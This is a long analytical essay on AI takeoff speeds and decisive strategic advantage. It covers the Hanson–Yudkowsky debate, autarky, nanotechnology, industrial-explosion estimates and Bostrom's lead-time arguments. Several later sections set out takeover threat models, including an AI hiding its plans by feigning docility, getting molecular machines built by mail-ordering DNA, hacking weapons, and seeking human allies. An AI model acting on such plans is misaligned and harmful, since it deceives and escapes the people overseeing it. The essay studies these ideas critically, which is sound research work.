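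An exponent above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff, because the starting speed matters as much as the exponent. Drexler's assemblers have an exponent of exactly 1, but with a copying time of 1,000 seconds they would finish ten doublings in under three hours. An AI with an exponent of 2 would need 40 years for ten doublings if the first took 20 years.

The exponent *a* determines whether a leader's relative advantage grows or shrinks. If two groups' assemblers double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant while both keep doubling. With *a* = 2, the ratio grows. A leader 30 days from the point where the formula becomes infinite is twice as capable as a rival following the same path 30 days behind. With one day left the leader is 31 times as capable, and with one hour left, 721 times. If *a* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so a late starter gradually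 catches up. AI research would therefore give one project a growing advantage over the rest only if *a* is above 1, and nobody has measured the exponent well.

An AI can also multiply by copying. Someone with enough spare computers (one kind of overhang) could turn one AI researcher into thousands in an afternoon. But each copy needs hardware, as each assembler needs chemicals, and a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. Copying could start the process quickly without raising *a* above 1.

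Assemblers can also be counted, but nobody knows what it means for a mind to be twice as intelligent. The model is useful only with some measure of I, such as the amount of research an AI gets done in a month, and different measures may give different exponents.

### Do the returns diminish?

Hanson argued in 1998 that as engineers get smarter, their work gets harder. Better software had greatly increased what a chip designer could do, but chips were not improving any faster than before. Students also learn the most valuable things first, and further schooling eventually benefits them less. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this in their 2008 debate.

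The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this kind of criticism furthest, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks the hypothesis needs strong evidence because it requires very fast growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow down.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. He relies on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep chips improving at the same rate. If AI research is like this, each improvement will take more work than the last.

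That does not by itself show that growth slows down, because a self-improving AI would also have more ability to put into the work. Suppose the difficulty of each further percentage gain rises as Iᵇ. The growth rate is then proportional to I/Iᵇ, so

dI/dt = kI²⁻ᵇ

and *a* is 2 − *b*. Growth speeds up if *b* is less than 1, meaning that ability rises faster than difficulty. In the 43 years to 2014, chip density doubled about every two years, for a total increase of roughly three million times, while the effort needed rose 18 times. That makes *b* about 0.19 and *a* about 1.8. If researchers had improved as fast as their chips, progress would have accelerated sharply.

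But researchers who run on chips might not improve as fast as the chips do. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. His two objections are much stronger together than alone, because if research ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, even the modest rise in difficulty seen in chips eventually slows progress.

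The reply is that a linear gain may look small only because of the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten, so as a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially. Research has no agreed rating scale, so the evidence from chess could support either side.

Yudkowsky came back to the problem in 2013 under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and used human evolution as evidence. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built laboratories. He took this to mean that modest increases in brainpower can have large effects. This is fair evidence against the view that returns must fall steeply at every level, but weaker evidence about what happens above the human level. It also doesn't show how much of the difference came from better brains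 and how much from language and culture, which let people build on the work of millions of others.

Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. In AI research, the bottleneck might be a large experiment that takes weeks on a fixed number of chips. An AI could design smaller experiments or run fewer wasteful ones, but it might still have to wait for some. Physical limits, such as the energy a computer uses and the size of an atom, must eventually stop growth, but they do not rule out a hard takeoff because the limit may be far above human ability.

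### AI research by AI

Part of Good's loop now exists. AI companies use their own models to write code and help with experiments, so AI systems are helping to build their successors.

We can infer little about the exponent from that alone. By Amdahl's law, if an AI did a quarter of the research instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only a third faster overall. If the AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few percent of the work, which may well be the hardest part to automate.

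Ten times as much code would not mean ten times as much progress, because some of it might be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and more code means more to review. It is also hard to tell how much of any acceleration comes from AI, because AI companies have been spending more on chips and staff at the same time.

The present loop also differs from the one Yudkowsky described in 1998, in which a seed AI rewrites its own code and immediately becomes more intelligent. Today's models mostly help with the software and experiments for a later model, which a company must then train on a huge number of chips over weeks or months. Each turn of the loop takes at least that long, however fast the models run. A takeoff within hours would require an AI that can make large improvements to itself without a new training run of that size.

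## Doing without the rest of the economy

A company that trains AI models gets nearly all its chips, electricity and buildings from other firms. It can't buy more chips than the chip factories make, however good its programs become. Drexler's leading force avoids this limit because its assemblers make their own parts. To outpace the whole world, a group has to produce most of what it uses, including most of the new knowledge, which is much harder than staying ahead of the nearest rival.

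In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of essays on their shared blog. They spent part of it on nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky thought was "much easier to understand" than AI.

### Why better tools were not enough

Yudkowsky started with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped in the 1960s that computers would make people better at inventing things, including better computers. The debate also involved an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps them secret and sells only what it makes with them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to overtake the world this way.

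One problem was that software helps people type up their ideas but not have them. Someone with a word processor may seem 20% more productive and yet be only 2% better at the kind of thinking that leads to new tools. The other problem was that almost all progress came from outside. If a group creates a share *s* of the progress it uses, and makes its own work better by a fraction *g*, then

overall gain = s × g

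A group that creates only 1% of its own progress and improves its work by 50% therefore gains only 0.5%, which Yudkowsky thought would be too small to notice. He also imagined a 50% gain that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together, these gains would make the group about 1.7 times as productive, which is little help if the outside world has a thousand times as many brains. Such a group can make good money, but Yudkowsky wrote that it "may as well join" the rest of the world rather than try to beat it.

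### A factory that contains its own suppliers

In *Total Nano Domination*, an essay of 27 November, Yudkowsky asks whether nanotechnology would spread as computing did. People had used computers to design better computers for decades, but no person, company or country had turned an early lead into control of the world. The nearest thing to an exception is perhaps the British codebreaking machines of the Second World War, which gave the Allies a military advantage but didn't help Britain build the next generation of computers faster than anyone else.

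Yudkowsky's explanation was that a computer company still buys chips from a chip maker and power from an electricity company. It could make its own, at great expense, but as long as it buys them it can't make them better or cheaper. Its improvements affect only the work it does itself. (He doubted that Engelbart could have taken off even with his own chip factory and power station.)

A nanofactory, by contrast, would build things from atoms, which Yudkowsky called an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts. If it could build solar cells, it could also supply its own energy. Its owners might need nothing from anyone else, so they could put everything they gained into further growth.

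He then imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, one of which succeeds a week before the others. He cited Freitas's calculation that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days. If the machines double every day, a week's lead gives an advantage of 128 to 1, so the winner of even a very close race could apparently take over the world.

Yudkowsky immediately raised two objections to his own story. The first was that replicating machines are not weapons. To rule, the winner would need something like advanced bombs or microscopic surveillance devices, which take a lot of engineering. A week might be nowhere near enough unless somebody had already published fully debugged designs.

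His other objection was that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one last expensive computer chip. If 25 countries are racing, sharing some results and hiding others, no country suddenly becomes the only one with self-replication. By the time one of them has machines that copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, many others have machines that copy themselves from prepared chemicals. All of them still have their old weapons, including nuclear missiles, which deter attacks with crude nanotechnology.

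This makes a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule one out. As with the lunar factory, machines that make 99% of themselves can grow only as fast as their supply of imported parts. Going from 99% to 100% is a small engineering step, but it removes that limit on growth. But a rival at 99% can still build 100 tons of machines for every ton of parts it obtains, and the leader would need time to outgrow it.

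Yudkowsky believed in a gradual ascent mainly because of debugging. When he read *Nanosystems*, he found Drexler's assumptions properly cautious except on this point. Drexler assumed that a broken component "fails visibly, immediately, and without side effects". Real components often fail invisibly, after a delay, and with side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. Perfect manufacturing would not remove the need for that kind of work.

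Still, he was not reassured. He asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American and Russian intelligence each reported that the other country would have self-replicating machines within a year. In that case, the danger would begin before anyone had a working machine.

### Fifty minutes and a year of thought

The essay then supposes that nanotechnology has arrived gradually and everyone has it. Several countries are racing to make uploads (human minds running on computers) that are healthy enough to do research. One succeeds a day before the rest, whose uploads still have seizures and memory faults. Its uploads run at ten thousand times human speed on the powerful computers that nanotechnology makes possible.

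In one hour the uploads have more than a year to think. Yudkowsky supposes this is enough for them to fix some of their own faults and reach a hundred thousand times human speed. The next hour then gives them eleven years, in which he supposes they reach a million times human speed. The leaders could publish their methods and let everyone join in, but they would have to trust that none of their partners was holding back a trick for running uploads ten times faster.

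Yudkowsky also gave a version with a much shorter lead. Uploads running at ten thousand times human speed do 347 days of thinking in fifty minutes. If one country finds a way to make its uploads think 50% faster and keeps it to itself for fifty minutes, its researchers gain almost half a year of extra thinking time. He supposed that they might use it to find two more improvements of the same size. Together, the three improvements make the uploads about 3.4 times as fast, so in the next fifty minutes the leading country gets more than three years of research while its rivals get about one.

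The result depends on when uploads arrive. If computers are still so slow that the first uploads run at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead gives the uploads only 14 minutes of thought. Yudkowsky agreed that such a lead would bring no special advantage.

Hanson asked whether the scenario assumed factories so independent that they could double in much less than a day, and so produce more uploads than all the other teams combined. Yudkowsky answered that the scenario depended on the computers already existing when the first good upload arrived, not on how fast factories could produce more. He suggested that a cubic metre of such computers and a megawatt of power might be enough to run more uploads than there were human researchers. The example therefore supports self-sufficiency less than it first seems to, because much of the leader's advantage comes from an overhang of computing power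 that the whole world economy could have built.

Yudkowsky expected that before this could happen, someone would use such computers to build a dangerous AI, and the world would end soon afterwards. He meant the example to show that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable". An optimizer here is anything that searches for better designs, and it is self-swallowing if it has taken over the work of its own suppliers and researchers.

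He compared the effects of sending three technologies into the past. A modern computer sent back to 1950 would probably not let anyone take over the world, not even the Soviet Union, because it could not make more computers. The owner of a single nanofactory with a library of designs might be able to take over, if he could develop and use new weapons fast enough. If an upload lived inside the nanofactory, the world might end in about five minutes.

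News reports often announce a battery that is 50% better but comes to nothing because nobody can make it cheaply. If factories could rebuild everything at once, a defence minister might have five minutes before every enemy weapon contained the new battery. The lead-time formula supports Yudkowsky here, because an advantage depends on the number of doublings that fit into a lead, and absorbing suppliers shortens the doubling time. Absorbing suppliers doesn't necessarily shorten the lead, which may depend on who has an idea first.

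### Hanson's reply: dreams of autarky

Hanson answered the same day with parts of an old essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001). It argues that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and so did the small tribes in which humans evolved. But in the last few centuries, people have become rich by specializing and trading across the world. Hanson suspected that futurists neglect this because they still picture their ideal community as a tribe.

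Hanson found the same mistake in plans for space colonies. A self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, but few people want to build one. He also found it in Drexler's desktop factories, which he called "genie nanotech". Americans spent about 15% of their national income on manufacturing, including about 5% on the physical equipment. Nanotechnology by itself would only have made the equipment cheap. If the equipment had been free, the country could have used the effort it saved to produce about 5% more. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single device would have to handle quality control, waste and errors without people, and Hanson thought this required far better AI than anyone had.

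Another of Hanson's examples was a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly outgrows everyone else. It requires a technology powerful enough to take over the world, whose progress depends only on that group's own work. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen one. He noted that regions cut off from others had always grown more slowly, and that as chips get harder to shrink, a richer world can spend more on the problem.

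He conceded that extreme self-sufficiency is physically possible, but thought the question was whether people would choose it once they had considered what they would give up. Small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but so were small groups that trade, which remained far ahead.

How much trade helps depends on how fast things grow, and Hanson's historical examples can't settle that. Suppose a factory must wait two weeks for a part from abroad. If it otherwise doubles every year, it loses about 4% of a doubling time, and a better or cheaper part easily makes up for that. If it doubles every 1,000 seconds, it could have doubled about 1,200 times while waiting, though limits on energy and materials would have stopped it long before. A fast replicator therefore has a strong reason to make its own parts, even poor ones. Hanson's argument against self-sufficiency is strong at ordinary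 growth rates but weaker for Drexler's assemblers, if they can copy themselves that fast.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing. Human operators would look after larger and larger systems and eventually disappear from some of them. Hanson replied that a fully automated factory could still depend on others, since each group might automate one stage of production and ship its products to the next.

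Yudkowsky pointed out that computers rarely work like this. A typical computer does its hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips instead of passing them to distant specialists, even though sending data costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing. Computing has since moved somewhat closer to Hanson's picture, because most people who use a large AI model send their questions to somebody else's data centre.

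### Total war or winner take all

Two days later, Hanson considered what might happen if people expected one group to win. Carl Shulman, a participant in the discussion, had written that any American or Chinese president who understood the issue would nationalize a company with a lead in uploads. Shulman added that a government able to control a population of uploads well enough for humans to keep their wealth could also use the uploads to create a singleton.

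In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson answered that people can describe any new technology as a war, because some gain more than others. In a total war, each side believes the other will accept only complete victory, and such a war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". People who expect one stop trading and sharing, which helps bring it about. Hanson preferred that companies with a new technology seek profits and let themselves depend on one another, expecting others to do the same. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

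He did concede that uploads could give one group a sudden lead if computers were already cheap and only one piece of the brain model was missing. The group that found that piece could gain enormous wealth and, if it believed it was in a total war, might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage.

Yudkowsky objected to the phrase. He had been calling such technologies "winner take all", which need not involve any fighting. In his reply he distinguished three kinds of technology:

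| How progress goes | If the groups don't share | If the groups share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | One group pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| With sudden cliffs, or hard to share | One group can dominate | One group can still dominate |

Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy is possible only in the middle row, where the result depends on whether people cooperate. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably belonged there and that AI belonged in the bottom row. He was conceding a lot about assemblers. If he was right, the countries racing to build them could prevent a single winner by sharing their results.

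He gave the example of an AI that doesn't care about people and is the only one with nanotechnology. It might value trade with humanity at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000, so it would take over. Even if it would lose everything by failing, it should still try whenever its chance of success is better than 1%. Hanson replied that an AI which sees itself in a total war will of course fight, but that Yudkowsky still needed "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI differs so much from every earlier technology.

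*Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky's essay of 30 November, distinguishes having the option to become a singleton from taking it. A technology may give one group that option, but what happens next depends on the group's values. He thought a future without any central authority would be terrible. Anyone able to attack would force everyone else to spend heavily on defence, competitors would race to use up the resources of space, and nobody could guarantee that slavery stayed forbidden everywhere. He therefore wanted some worldwide rules even if no AI ever took off quickly, in which case he would support a constitution for uploads under majority control.

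He also asked Hanson what he would do if one group really could take everything. Hanson answered that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war. He later added that, on Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, and that a singleton might be desirable if people could choose which kind they got. But he was wary of the war that creating one might require. Hanson wrote that announcing you are building an AI that will take over the world sounds like a declaration of war on everybody else. Yudkowsky protested that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket.

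A project that can't take over the world may still provoke a dangerous response by saying it will, so Hanson's warning doesn't depend on who was right about AI.

In another post that day, Hanson said he found it hardest to believe that an AI could double in ability within an hour or so, far faster than past growth suggested and far faster than other teams could react. This left speed as the main disagreement. Competitors can buy, copy or steal an AI's improvements, and trade can keep up, if the AI takes years to improve but not if it takes hours.

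### Would the improvements stay with one AI?

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky gave another reason why an AI might not need the world's help. He pointed out that programmers starting a new AI project could get raw data from others but could not buy learned skills and plug them in, because AIs with different designs store knowledge differently. Even two copies of the same program that see an apple for the first time will each form their own ideas about it, in what amounts to a private language. An AI might therefore find it easier to learn things for itself than to import them.

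He allowed that he could be wrong, and that many AIs might trade their discoveries and improve together. Humans would still be in trouble, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain. People would be like a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology.

Today's leading models are more alike than the projects Yudkowsky was describing. Most of them share a basic design, and a developer can train one model on another's answers, so some abilities do pass from company to company. No one can simply transfer a skill directly between models with different structures, but the barrier to sharing abilities is lower than Yudkowsky expected, which supports Hanson's side of the argument.

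### The industrial explosion

Neither man had calculated how fast an economy could grow without human workers. Researchers have since tried to do so for ordinary machines, without assemblers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, estimates that robot factories that build more robot factories could double in number about once a year with existing physical technology. In its account, people directed by AI would do the physical work first, followed by the robot factories and later by machines that build with atomic precision.

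In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week in the long run. Biology is one guide to such speeds, since small organisms copy themselves quickly. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected to treating biological speeds as an upper limit, because there is no reason evolution would have found the fastest possible replicator, just as a cheetah's speed sets no limit for machines. But organisms make only more organisms, so their speed doesn't tell us how fast a machine could replicate if it also had to make chips and motors.

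The most detailed calculation starts from official statistics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. With no consumption and no foreign trade, all output has to go to one of three uses:

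x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *x* is the list of what each industry produces. *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed for the economy to grow at the rate *g*. The highest *g* for which the equation has a workable solution is the fastest rate at which the economy can copy itself. As with assemblers, the doubling time is about 0.69/*g*.

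Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one complication after another. These are the results for factories that run around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
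| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots make little difference to the result because they are cheap compared with what they produce. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces $30-per-hour labour day and night pays for itself in six weeks. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the automation. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for cheaper equipment and other changes in how factories work, and arrives at four to eight months.

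On these figures, an economy without human workers could supply itself and still grow many times faster than today's, which answers one of Hanson's objections. Binder adds that the economy wouldn't need to automate every job. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and there would be enough of them until production had grown twentyfold. This is another case of partial closure, with human labour as the imported part.

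But the economy in the calculation is as large and varied as that of the United States, and it keeps the whole network of mines, steelworks and chip factories that Hanson described. The calculation shows that a large country could do without its workers, but not that a laboratory could do without the rest of the economy. Binder also expects total production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy makes few robots and too few machine tools. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and rivals would almost certainly notice.

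Once growth reached full speed, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. That is a serious military advantage, but it is small compared with what Drexler expected from a lead of days.

Today's robot makers depend heavily on suppliers. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and the robots were mostly for research and publicity. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was doubling only every eight years. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everything goes well, and usually more than two years in the West.

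The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids per year. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers can expand the supply, and that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids per year by the end of 2030. Their estimate leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production later.

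The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did the research, while automating research alone might not. Yudkowsky's takeoff begins with research, so if they are right, an AI that had taken over all of its own research might still be held back by the physical economy.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* project follows 12 economic indicators and reports "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". One would expect this before full automation, so it is a poor guide to what would happen afterwards. In a note posted with an interview by Moorhouse (2026), a reader of Binder's article wrote that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

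### Could an AI skip the factories?

If an AI wanted to get rid of people, spending several years visibly building factories could give them time to stop it. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could build a small industry of its own faster, using biology or molecular nanotechnology. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he described "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that would live on sunlight and air. He presented them as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since he could think of them himself.

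Critics pointed out in 2023 that he had coined the phrase himself and that it was not a scientific term. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen. Supporters of assemblers use it much more loosely, for almost any very strong, stiff material. The more important criticism was about the results of attempts to build things this way.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, had hoped to assemble complex structures by about 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Its researchers published mainly theory and computer simulations. In one simulation, a tool was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tip containing germanium pulled the atoms off again four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which shows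 how much such results depend on the method.

Only one experimental team joined. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticized Drexler's designs before he agreed to test them. His team worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few blurred images of the surface. A microscope tip that loses its shape is easy to repair on silicon, but on diamond the team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch, and never placed carbon atoms on diamond.

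This is good evidence that the diamond route is hard for people and that theory can miss practical obstacles. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The engineer Carl Feynman had made an exception for superintelligence in the Extropians' 1997 debate. The project was also small and short of money, and a better designer might choose another material. Defenders of Yudkowsky add that living cells prove microscopic self-copying factories are possible.

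An AI that depends on data centres, however, needs replacements for the chips, power stations and repair crews that keep it running, and bacteria that copy themselves supply none of these. It would have to use biological machines to build a new kind of computer, or to build the tools that make one. Critics reply that this step needs evidence, because the existence of bacteria doesn't show that an AI could replace enormous supply chains without many slow experiments.

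Other defenders say that the danger from AI doesn't require nanotechnology. If people fill homes and factories with robots over the coming decades, an AI could take them over and would not need a secret industry. This claim is more modest and easier to believe, but it lacks the speed that made the nanotechnology version so alarming. People would openly build the robots that let the AI do without them, and they would have years in which to stop.

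Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use some of both ideas in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its central story, an escaped AI needs human workers for a long time and keeps civilization going until machines can replace them. It acquires advanced molecular technology only later. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and say that real events would be different. They are confident only that the AI would win, much as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a champion without knowing the moves.

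## When an AI project's lead would be decisive

An AI that escapes into a world of ordinary people faces no rivals of equal ability. If several laboratories are building similar systems, the leader also has to beat the others, and it may have only a few months to do so. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to work out when so short a lead would be decisive.

In Bostrom's sense, a lead is decisive only if it is enough for complete world domination. A project can be richer and better armed than all its rivals and still fall short if one of them can refuse its orders and survive. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), an essay published five years before his book of the same title, left open whether the change would be "abrupt and singular" or "more gradual and multi-polar".

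### Takeoff time and lead time

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the size of the leader's lead. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. If the takeoff lasts three days and the nearest rival is four months behind, the leader finishes long before the rival begins. If it lasts thirty years, a four-month lead hardly matters, and many projects will go through it at the same time. With a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

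To see what gaps are normal, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
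| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its power from fusion. The 36 months run to the full hydrogen bomb of 1955.)

All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. They average about 26 months, but three are four months or less and the other three are at least three years. They are therefore little help in judging whether a lead would be decisive in a moderate takeoff, where the size of the gap matters most.

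All six projects also needed large factories or rockets. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might resemble AI more closely, and these can stay secret for years. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978.

Rivals can usually catch up by copying, but Bostrom doubted that copying gets easier the further behind they are. A laboratory a generation behind may be unable to use what it steals, much as a cyclist who drops too far behind another loses shelter from the wind. An AI that does its own research would also leak less than a human staff, because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

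A lead can be decisive even when it is shorter than the takeoff, if progress speeds up during the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the lead is six months. A project needs nine months to reach the "crossover" and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The crossover is the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its programmers and everyone else combined. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month 15.

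Behind this is a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, people supply a constant effort *c*, and the AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, so its ability I doubles every 18 months. From the crossover on, its own effort counts too:

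dI/dt = (c + I) × I

After the crossover, the leader's ability next doubles in seven and a half months, and the formula reaches infinity after 18 months. A rival six months behind on the same path has about four-fifths of the leader's ability when the leader reaches the crossover. The leader is 2.3 times as able as its rival a year after the crossover, 8 times as able after 17 months, and 69 times as able three days before the formula reaches infinity. Most of the advantage appears in the last few weeks, when the formula is least believable.

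Bostrom meant the equations only as illustrations, and wrote that nobody knew much about how recalcitrance changes near the human level. Brundage (2015) collected some early doubts in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a favourable review of the book. Hanson thought of intelligence as many separate skills, so that there is "no one place to improve it". Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology's progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might one day run into a wall of complexity, and pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

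### Why an AI might use a lead that people would not

The United States did not conquer the world while it alone had atomic bombs, and Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organization might hold back. Most people and governments value each extra bit of wealth or land less than the last, so a state will not normally bet all its territory on a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the chance rose to 11%. Human leaders also follow moral rules, and they know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned.

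Human plotters can't trust each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to keep the existing rules. Bostrom argued that a single AI does not have this problem. Thousands of copies of it would avoid the problem too if they all had the same goals, but not if they served different owners or their goals diverged.

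War is also expensive, though a big enough lead makes it cheaper. Bostrom imagined a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and an even more advanced one that could persuade them to give up their weapons. If such a nation then set up a fair world government, he was not sure there would be any good moral objection.

He concluded that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to use a decisive lead. By the same reasoning, it would be more likely to gamble on a lead that is not decisive, so several such AIs could start a war that none of them wins.

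### What nanotechnology still does in the argument

Up to this point, Bostrom's argument does not depend on molecular nanotechnology being possible. He uses nanotechnology to explain how a computer program could take over the physical world.

Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI gain a decisive advantage: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8* (notes from an online reading group) explains that he calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do. An AI that is good enough at improving itself can acquire the other five.

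In Bostrom's takeover story, people build a seed AI, which improves itself until it is far more capable than they are. It then prepares in secret, perhaps pretending to be docile, and finally acts in the open. Nanotechnology makes the preparation easier to hide, because a weapon that copies itself can start from a stock too small to find. It also lets the AI act quickly once it is in the open. Bostrom imagined molecular factories covering the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computers, perhaps within days or weeks. He borrowed Yudkowsky's version of Drexler's protein route to explain how the AI could make the first molecular machines. In this version, the AI designs proteins, orders the DNA for them by post and gets someone to mix the results.

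Bostrom thought an AI might be able to take over without new weapons, by hacking existing ones, manipulating financial markets or gaining control of a political system. But he thought these methods might be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building at molecular speed. Speed matters because the leader has to use its lead before a rival catches up. Suppose a project has a six-month lead and goes through its takeoff in a week. If it can build its own industry in another week, it has more than five months to spare. If it needs ordinary robot factories that take three years to build, its rival will have had superintelligence for two and a half years by the time the factories are ready. The leader would have to stop the rival some other way, such as by hacking.

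Even a long lead is useful only if intelligence brings power. Bostrom wrote that a fairly small gain in brainpower had given humans control of the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that much larger gains earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant, rather than a human, is to a mouse. Elephants do not control mice, which live well enough alongside them. The comparison probably understates the danger, because a superintelligence would design machines, which elephants cannot do.

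### Speed, lead and decisiveness

Bostrom reasons from a fast takeoff to one project in front, and from there to a decisive lead. People often treat these as a single claim, but each can be true without the others:

| Case | Fast takeoff | One project far ahead | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of companies download the same program, which becomes superintelligent within a week | Yes | No | No |
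| China keeps the secret of silk for over two thousand years | No | Yes | No |
| A group of allied countries with similar AI outgrows everyone else over several decades | No | No | Yes, for the group |
| One laboratory gets superintelligence in a week, but a nuclear-armed rival destroys its data centres | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spain conquers the Aztecs and the Incas | No | Yes | Yes, locally |

The case with thousands of companies resembles a point Katja Grace (2014) made in *Superintelligence 7*, another set of notes from the reading group. The copies of an AI might together be far more capable than humanity, yet give nobody a decisive advantage because different people control them. She thought new technologies usually turn out this way.

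In the comments below her notes, one reader pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards had also brought diseases they were immune to, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. If he is right, an AI might need much less industry of its own than Bostrom's story suggests.

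### Can gradual progress produce a winner?

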